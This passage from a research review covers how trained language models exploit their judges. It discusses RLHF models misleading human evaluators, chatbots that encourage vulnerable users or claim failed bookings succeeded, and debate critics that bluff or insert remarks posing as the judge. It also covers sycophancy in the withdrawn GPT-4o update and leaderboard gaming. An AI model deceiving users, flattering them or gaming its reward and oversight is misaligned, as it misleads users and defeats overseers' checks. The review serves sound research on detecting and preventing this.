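Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training was unrealistic and made hacking almost inevitable. They examined the code and found that the model in training saw only roughly the first 482 tokens of each story. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models saw none of the story. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so training could only make the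 model's arguments sound more plausible.

Another symptom was that the trained model picked the same option (A or B) about 98% of the time. Before training, the model already picked B in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the hacking disappeared. In a third run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but brought back the original flaws, cutting the stories short for the model and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

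Chandna and colleagues define hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, so they count this third run as free of hacking. Wen and colleagues used a looser test, in which approval rises without a matching rise in accuracy. By that test, a run that stays near chance could still be a bad sign. Missing information probably explains why the model didn't learn the task, but the third run suggests that it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell.

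Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because people who supervise AI also lack the time to check long texts. Their critics objected that the paper doesn't mention this choice. The critics also found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and capped the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable ones, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

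The criticism mainly concerns how often ordinary training would teach a model to mislead, and on that point it is persuasive. It weakens the evidence on transfer less. Whatever produced the arguments, they succeeded with a reward model that couldn't see the story and then with new people who could read it. Chandna and colleagues didn't ask people to judge their corrected model, so we don't know whether its remaining mistakes, on 28% of the questions, would also have convinced a held-out judge.

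### Learning which users to mislead

A model can treat judges differently only if it can tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when it can. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to a drug. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. A short background text described each user's character, and the minority's implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained model also answered the same user differently depending on which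 kind of description it was given. The pattern held when the description didn't mention gullibility, so the model could pick up on other cues.

This is the clearest case of a model learning to behave differently with different judges. To see why such a small minority is enough, suppose vulnerable users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of good advice.

| What the model does | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
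|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Encourages everyone | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Treats the groups differently | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that has no information about its users can't treat them differently, so it scores highest by giving everyone good advice. Once it can identify vulnerable users, it gains two more points by misleading them, without losing any points with other users.

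Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting. In ordinary human-feedback training, the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters on average. This protection disappears when raters talk to the model before rating it, because the conversation reveals something about them. It also doesn't help if the same person decides every case, because the model can then learn what works on that person without having to identify them.

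Checks based on averages easily miss targeted behaviour. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A panel of ten randomly chosen users would include a vulnerable one only about 18% of the time. Even then, the other nine would notice the problem only if they read that user's conversation.

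An outsider who reads the conversation can often spot the problem. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to assess the trained models' behaviour, and in the therapy conversations it reliably identified the harmful answers that vulnerable users had approved. It did worse where the manipulation was subtler. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, got an error message that the user couldn't see and learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one, a tactic that both the users and GPT-4o-mini accepted.

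Mixing in safety training data also did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Similar problems appeared in a second family of models, Google's Gemma 2.

The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn about its judges through training, but not how many real people would reward such answers. Other simulated users didn't rate the answers given to the vulnerable ones, so apart from the checks by GPT-4o-mini, there is no direct measure of whether other users would also rate those answers highly.

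### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Models that have finished training also adjust to what they are told about a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. They kept 145 questions on which each model gave consistent answers. They then described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own and asked the model which side it would rather defend. For example, one model that put duty before revenge faced a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

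All four models abandoned their original position much more often when they had a description of the judge than when they had none. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

This experiment couldn't show whether switching sides wins more debates, because the vindictive judge existed only in the debaters' instructions. The real judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. With that judge, debaters did better when they defended what they had originally believed.

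Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. It chose the same side of a question in about 78% of consultancies and 85% of debates, whichever model was arguing and however it argued. If language models tend to share moral views, a debater that argues for its own view is usually arguing for what the judge already thinks.

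The team also used a second AI judge, GPT-5, for a different task. GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model for and against the model's own belief, and it usually rated the arguments against that belief as clearer and more relevant. Yet the model won more debates when it argued for its belief. The two judges may have responded to different things, or winning a debate may depend on more than the clarity of the arguments. Having both judges decide the same debates would separate these explanations.

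### A critic for a judge that never changes

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the first study in this report to train a model in debate. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces human ratings with those of an AI judge. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge was frozen, meaning it learned nothing during training.

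In the simpler version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that saw the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts each time. If six of the eight favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to claim authority, skip steps and declare problems faulty. It also began adding remarks written as if they came from other participants, such as the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

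With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed much more closely related to the truth, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on new questions was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The team acknowledges that its statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point improvement, because they treat several answers to the same question as independent. Preventing the fall in accuracy matters more than that improvement, because on tasks without an answer key nobody would know when the model had reached its peak and training should stop.

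These benefits depended on limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. The model's accuracy then collapsed, according to a shorter account by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake.

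Even with a limit, the critic was not reliably honest. It pointed out real gaps in the solutions but also quibbled over wording and used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution was wrong. Instructions to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because the critic was rewarded only for opposing the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly accept this. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, and they discard it after training, keeping only the solver.

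The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The model then hacked the judge faster, and the critic could invent errors without being caught. Letting the solver reply to the critic offset much of the harm, and accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge with a critic alone. A reply had not helped with the stronger judge.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. So an AI that knows the answer may still have trouble convincing a particular judge of it.

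Asking the judge to compare two solutions instead of assessing one didn't help either. The model hacked these comparisons faster, because the judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness. Ordinary human-feedback training also relies on comparisons, but this result comes from a preliminary experiment with one AI judge.

Kenton and colleagues tested their models on new questions but not with a new judge. What the model learned about its judge carried over easily to new questions. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new questions than on the ones it had practised, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts showed a smaller gap in reward. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A tactic that succeeds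 on hundreds of new questions can therefore look like a general ability but work on only one judge.

### Why a similar experiment turned out differently

Another team's debate experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also used mathematics problems, a solver, a critic and an AI judge, but its result was less reassuring. Although the solver became more accurate, the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to condemn correct solutions.

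That team compared two judges, a small Llama model and a copy of the Qwen model that was debating. With the Llama judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic. With the Qwen judge, the methods produced similar results, probably because this judge could recognise nearly all the correct solutions from the start. In the longer of two debate formats, both judges rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on, the Llama judge quickly and the Qwen judge gradually. With both judges, the critic made similar harsh, emotional attacks in its final speech, sometimes after first agreeing with the solution.

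The same tactic worked on two judges, so it probably exploits a weakness they share. But each critic was tested on the same judge it had trained against, so this isn't a test of transfer. That would require testing the critic trained against the Llama judge on the Qwen judge, and vice versa. The results also came from a single training run for each method.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because training requires only that the judge favour correct solutions over wrong ones, not that it be right most of the time. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later accepts 20% and 5%. It now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward.

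Kenton and colleagues think the experiments had different results mainly because the other team's problems were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Easy problems could well encourage critics to be dishonest. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most 10% of debates, so it has a lot to gain from bluffing. If only half are correct, it can win up to half the debates by being honest.

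The length limit on critiques is at least as plausible an explanation. In the Qwen experiment, each speech could run to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words, compared with the 50 to 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed. When Kenton's team removed the limit, its critic also overpowered the judge, even though the problems were hard. Speaking last doesn't explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton's main experiment. The models and training methods differed too, so settling the matter would take an experiment that changed only the difficulty of the problems or only the word limit.

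### Selecting answers for three different judges

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, studied a cheaper substitute that involved no training. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. They then calculated which solutions would win if the solver could pick the judge's favourite from up to 20. The problems came from programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, and three openly available models served as judges.

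When a judge chose among programs without hearing a critic, the ones it picked were less likely to be correct than randomly chosen ones. But on the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. The same amount of selection can help or harm, depending on how well the judge understands the task.

Adding a critic removed the harm in programming, which agrees with Kenton's result. But using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. The general pattern was similar for all three judges.

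The three judges' averages could be similar whether they picked the same wrong programs or different ones. The researchers checked whether each judge chose well by comparing its selected solutions with the correct answers, but that doesn't establish whether its choices would persuade another judge.

A second judge would add little to the cost. Generating the solutions, critiques and replies cost about $500 per problem, while judging them cost about $3. If all three judges rated the same solutions, one could take the wrong solution that the first judge rated highest and see how the other two rated it.

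### From AI judges to people

AI judges suit this research because they can decide millions of cases and researchers can copy, freeze or weaken them. Experiments with them show that a model trained hard enough to convince a fixed judge will often find the judge's weaknesses, and that an opponent can slow this down. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that the first finding holds for any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

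A frozen AI judge responds to the same odd remark the same way every time, while a person who has read it in 50 solutions is likely to grow suspicious. But in human-feedback training, the model being trained usually learns from a reward model, which is fitted to earlier human verdicts and then frozen. The model being trained can therefore keep exploiting a weakness that people would have noticed by then.

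The particular tactics may not work on people. A solution that contains remarks posing as the judge's own would probably puzzle a person more than persuade them. Length and technical language are more worrying, since Liu and colleagues found signs that these styles influence people too. Only experiments with people can show which tactics work on them, and of the studies described here, only the one by Wen and colleagues showed a trained model's answers to human judges.

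Repeated verdicts from one AI judge are also weak evidence of how much different people would agree. Averaging eight verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces the judge's random variation but not its consistent quirks. Different AI judges may still resemble one another more than people do, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Kenton and colleagues raise this concern about their own experiment, in which the solver and the judge belonged to the same family of models.

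Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to supply most rewards in future, with people designing the rules of debate and auditing the results. For tasks without an answer key, they suggest using a more powerful held-out AI judge as a substitute. Such a judge could expose tactics that work only on the weaker one. But if both judges approved of the trained model's answers, researchers would still need to find out whether the model had become more accurate or had learned to exploit an error that both judges make. A human auditor might not be able to tell either, because, as Wen and colleagues warn, developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled like anyone else.

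## Deployed systems: what ratings from many people reward

Companies that train public chatbots usually pool ratings from many contractors and users. According to the model in the theory section, pooling should cancel most of the raters' individual quirks and leave what they share, including their weaknesses. Some well-known product failures fit this pattern, but it is harder to tell whether the flaws pleased nearly everyone or only some users.

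### How pooling hides an objection

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion they had in mind.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of satisfaction if an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% lose 20 points if it doesn't. Mentioning the grant would raise average satisfaction by 3.2 points. But a comparison records only which answer a user prefers, so 80% of the choices favour leaving the grant out, and the reward model gives that answer the higher score. The scores would be the same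 if the poorer students had lost 1 point instead of 20.

A minority's objection can count for more when there are more than two possible answers than when there are only two. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose answer A is well written but contains a mistake. The 60% of raters who miss the mistake rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% who notice it rank them B, C, A. B then ranks first, with an average of 70% to A's 60%, even though most raters prefer A.

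| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

If raters compare only A and B, A gets the higher score. Adding C puts B ahead, because the raters who noticed the mistake prefer even C to A. Whether their objection changes the result therefore depends on which other answers the developers include. The rule also gives raters a reason to exaggerate, since someone who slightly prefers B to A can lower A's score further by also ranking it below C.

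Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained one version of the model on each kind of rating alone, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for one kind and 77% for the other. When they mixed the two kinds, the figure fell to 53%, so the model had detected the disagreement even though the ratings weren't labelled by kind.

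They then scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that divide raters. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on harmless prompts. Like other comparisons of judges, this approach can't detect an error that all the judges make.

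### How much raters disagree, and about what

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models in late 2023. They chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to include controversial ones. They rated replies from up to four models to each opening message. The models' ranking depended on who was rating. One model fell seven places when only ratings from participants in Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only ratings from participants in Africa were. Rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a good deal, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

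In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite of the four. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. But four equally good models would each win 25% of the time, and even people with identical tastes would sometimes choose different models, because participants wrote different questions and the quality of each model's replies varies from one question to the next. Preferences still differed, however, within a cluster of near-identical questions, such as whether God exists, from seven religious and seven irreligious people.

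A larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found more agreement between groups. In it, 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If group rankings were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average difference would be about 9.3 places. Still, one model ranked first among Americans under 35 but tenth among British people aged 55 and over.

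Part of the disagreement between raters is probably noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged some pairs of personalised answers twice, in separate sessions, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Two people with identical tastes and the same level of inconsistency would also agree only about 68% of the time. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so lasting differences of taste may explain little of their disagreement. But the two tasks were different, and with so few repeated comparisons, the true value of the 68% figure could be from about 57% to 79%.

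*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 200 cases in which raters disagreed. Some disagreements were over how to organise an answer, taste in creative requests, or whether and how a chatbot should refuse. In these cases, neither rater is necessarily wrong. Other disagreements arose because a mistake was hard to spot or raters differed about how much it mattered. A reward model that receives only the votes can't distinguish a mistake that one rater missed from a difference in taste.

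Raters also share some preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts and two non-experts. Both groups favoured longer, more structured and more formal answers, the non-experts somewhat more strongly. The difference seems to be one of degree, as between Ana and Ben, though the study compares group averages, not individuals.

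Raters may look more alike than they are because they choose from similar answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone struggling with a loss. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same everyday questions in English. The range of values in the models' answers covered the preferences of only 41% of people.

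When a model wrote four replies to a question in the ordinary way, only 15% of these sets included at least one reply that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. Raters can't choose a reply they never see, so high agreement in an ordinary collection of ratings may partly reflect how similar the replies are.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

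On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger, and four days later the company began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to a combination of changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

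Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the update and were compared with users who didn't. The results suggested that people liked the update, and automated tests also looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

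The testers acted somewhat like held-out judges, but they could also compare conversations. A compliment may seem deserved to the user who receives it, while a tester who tries many conversations can notice that the model compliments everybody.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a Khaleej Times article that draws on interviews with employees, reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The flaw evidently didn't put off enough people to outweigh this overall preference. But neither of OpenAI's two accounts breaks the results down by user. The average could be the same whether most people liked the update a little or a smaller group liked it a lot and most others hardly noticed the change.

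Other evidence suggests that flattery appeals to many people, at least in the short term. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments on personal conflicts. People who talked to a sycophantic AI system became more convinced that they were in the right and were more likely to say they would use it again. But in *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, the Collective Intelligence Project reports from its survey that users prone to delusional ideas were more likely both to seek validation from AI and to feel patronised by it. Such a user might give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and still come to distrust the chatbot, which would fit OpenAI's admission in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

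*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on who rewards agreement. The researchers used an AI grader to measure how far each answer agreed with the user's claims in three collections of human ratings. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

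| Collection of ratings | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, collected by Zhang's team | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that agreed with them, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured answers that didn't. So the preference for unjustified agreement varies between groups of raters.

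The reason for this difference is unclear, because nobody assigned the raters to the three projects at random. Chatbot Arena's visitors choose to take part and judge replies to their own messages. Community Alignment paid its raters, recruited them in five countries and supplied many of the opening prompts. The raters may have different tastes, people in general may be more forgiving of an answer that takes their own side, or the difference may come from the answers, which also varied between projects.

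An A/B test can show whether a new version pleases users more on average, but not whether an answer that pleased one user would also please others, because each user rates only the answers they receive. To find that out, OpenAI would have to show the answer to other people, chosen at random. Community Alignment comes closer to such a test, because at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, but those answers were not chosen to please a particular user.

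### Leaderboards based on visitors' votes

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Visitors may ask anything, and they don't know which two models are answering. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's own description, says visitors use their own grading standards because setting consistent ones for so many people would be difficult. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents.

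These votes are reasonably close to expert opinion. *VisionArena* (2024) reports that on a version of the site for questions about images, visitors and experts chose the same answer 72% of the time when neither declared a tie. Two experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. However, experts and visitors may share some weaknesses.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to the site in April 2025 differed from the one it released to the public. After users noticed, the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. The public version later ranked below several older models.

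Findeis and colleagues had an AI model compare the two versions' answers to the same questions. The Arena version's answers were almost always longer and more enthusiastic, and they used more bold and italic text. In earlier data, Chatbot Arena's visitors had shown only a moderate preference for length. They chose the longer answer about 58% of the time, assuming that every pair of answers differed in length. A model that always gave the longer answer could still gain a large advantage, since winning 58% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent is worth about 56 points on the site's scale.

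Experts and non-experts elsewhere also preferred longer answers, so the customised model probably appealed to a taste that many visitors shared. But a 58% preference for longer answers doesn't mean that most individuals prefer them. Everyone might lean slightly towards longer answers, or 16% of visitors might always choose them while the rest have no preference. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found that different groups in the site's data can disagree about which of two models they prefer. Only one visitor normally votes on each pair of answers, so the votes don't show how other visitors would have judged the same answers.

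*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general problem. Some companies could test many versions privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them learn what its visitors like. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

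The site's operator, LMArena, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that every developer may test several versions and that this policy has been public since March 2024. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions raises a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Against an equal opponent, that would raise a model's share of the votes from 50% to about 51.6%. LMArena also says the advantage disappears as new votes arrive, and it promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model has received 2,000 votes after its release.

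New voters act as held-out judges, so they can correct a score that was high by luck. But they can't correct for a taste they share with the earlier voters, so a version that won because it wrote long, enthusiastic answers would keep winning. LMArena considers it a benefit that the site helps developers find the version people like best. That is reasonable if the aim is to please visitors, but less so if the ranking is meant to show which model gives the most accurate answers.

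The two sides also disagree about training on the site's data. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of it and found that using more raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators replied that this test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena. The objection is fair, because nobody showed these models' answers to the site's visitors. The experiment suggests that models can learn from the data to give answers an AI judge prefers, but it doesn't show how much of that gain would carry over to human judges.

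The operators have also begun to adjust scores for the effects of formatting and sentiment. This requires someone to decide that visitors' liking for bold text and lists shouldn't count as a sign of quality, and that decision can't be derived from the votes.

### Fitting the reward to each user

One response to disagreement among raters is to stop pooling their ratings. A personalised reward model receives information about the user as well as the prompt and the response, so it can score the same response differently for different people. A chatbot can also personalise its answers without further training, by keeping a memory of earlier conversations or a short profile of the user.

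Personalisation clearly helps when people legitimately want different things. A religious user and a secular one can each receive the kind of comfort they prefer, and the student who needs the Pell Grant can hear about it even if most users would rather not. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that a single default personality couldn't suit all 500 million weekly users and promised them more control. Personalisation could also help people who dislike flattery avoid it.

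The drawback of fitting a reward to one user is that nobody else's opinion counts. Suppose a user likes to hear that every business plan they propose is brilliant. Raters who find such praise absurd help to discourage it when the reward is pooled, but a reward fitted to this user does nothing to discourage it, and other people are unlikely to read the conversation. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to encourage harmful plans only with the simulated users who rewarded it.

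In the theory section's model, an answer chosen by the user alone pleases that user more than one chosen by a very large panel, but it is less sound. Whether this is an improvement depends on what is in x, the part of the user's reaction that is specific to them. If x is a preference for short answers or religious language, the user gets something valuable for a small loss in soundness. If x is a gap in knowledge or a weakness for praise, the answer is worse and the user is more convinced by it, yet their ratings look the same as in the first case.

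Experiments suggest that giving a model a profile of the user can make it agree inappropriately more often, though the effect varies between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages from invented users that invited agreement, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

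The researchers put the profiles in the models' instructions rather than training the models on individual users' ratings. Such training might have a larger or smaller effect. Their results also don't mean that personalisation has to produce flattery. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise found more agreement when models had a memory of the user, with exceptions. It points out that a model can take account of how users see themselves and still offer criticism.

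A style intended for some users can spread to others. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* links the habit to a personality that ChatGPT users can choose, but the habit also appeared in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI says a single goblin could be harmless or even charming. Someone rating one such answer would have had no reason to object. The problem became obvious only to people who saw many of them.

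A possible compromise is to personalise style but not substance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile, or summarising it differently, when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. Someone still has to decide which questions those are, and the hardest ones involve both the user's preferences and the facts. For instance, a user who asks whether to leave a secure job needs an answer that reflects their appetite for risk but doesn't exaggerate their chances of success.

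## Tests of panels: does adding different judges catch bad arguments?

When a system fits its answers to one user, nobody else's reaction can correct that user's mistakes. The judges on a panel all look at the same case, and each may notice what the others missed. How much this helps depends on how the panel decides and whether its members make different mistakes.

### Five ways to use a panel

The simplest way to combine judges' decisions is a majority vote. Suppose three judges decide whether to accept an AI system's arguments. Each accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, and they err independently.

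| Rule | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 80% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 35% |
| All three must accept | 51% | 6% |

A majority vote of three judges is slightly better than one judge at rejecting unsound arguments. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept an argument rejects most of the unsound ones, but also about half of the sound ones. If the same 40% of unsound arguments fool all three judges, both rules accept that 40%.

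A panel can also weight votes by confidence. If two judges choose answer A with confidence of 40 and 45 out of 100, and a third chooses B with 95, A wins an ordinary vote but B wins the weighted one by 95 to 85. Weighting helps if confident judges are right more often, perhaps because they know the subject.

A third method is to let the members discuss the case first. A judge who has found a flaw in an argument can then explain it to the others, but a confident judge who is wrong can also mislead them.

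An overseer can also accept unanimous verdicts and send split ones to an expert. This misses errors that all the judges share. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses an ancient response to that problem. In the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, a unanimous vote to convict freed the defendant. Standard voting theory assumes that judges err independently, so each extra vote to convict is further evidence of guilt. The paper argues that the Sanhedrin's logic applies to any group that judges together and could be captured. An AI system trained to win a panel's approval might capture the panel. Overseers could guard against this by also sending the expert a random sample of unanimous verdicts. If 5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict, though the expert still has to recognise it.

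Finally, held-out judges can help check whether a trained system has learned something that works only on the judges used to train it. Suppose approval rises from 60% to 75% among the training judges but stays at 60% among the held-out ones. An auditor would need about 150 verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, and about 1,250 to detect a gap of 5 points. Held-out judges also lose their value if developers keep adjusting the model until those judges approve, because the model is then being selected for their approval too.

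### The theoretical case for panels

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors, and argues that a diverse panel of judges could reduce this risk. Irving notes that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

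In recursive debate, the debaters split a large question into smaller ones until a person can judge a single small claim. A panel could be valuable there, as an invented example suggests. Suppose an argument rests on 200 small claims and a judge is wrong about 1% of such claims. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 200 is 87%, and a dishonest debater who knows the judge well can steer the debate towards that claim. If three judges vote and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong about at least one claim falls to about 6%. But if all three share a tenth of their errors, the chance is about 22%.

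Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how well judges' confidence reflects their accuracy, what kinds of diversity help, whether discussion improves verdicts, and whether panels should combine people and AI judges. They predict that a majority vote will preserve biases the judges share, however large the panel. They also argue that average accuracy is not the right test, because a debater may seek out the claims on which a panel does worst.

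### People judging unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas with 507 people, using ten scientific or technological developments such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for instance about whether scientists had ever captured an image of a black hole. The researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs.

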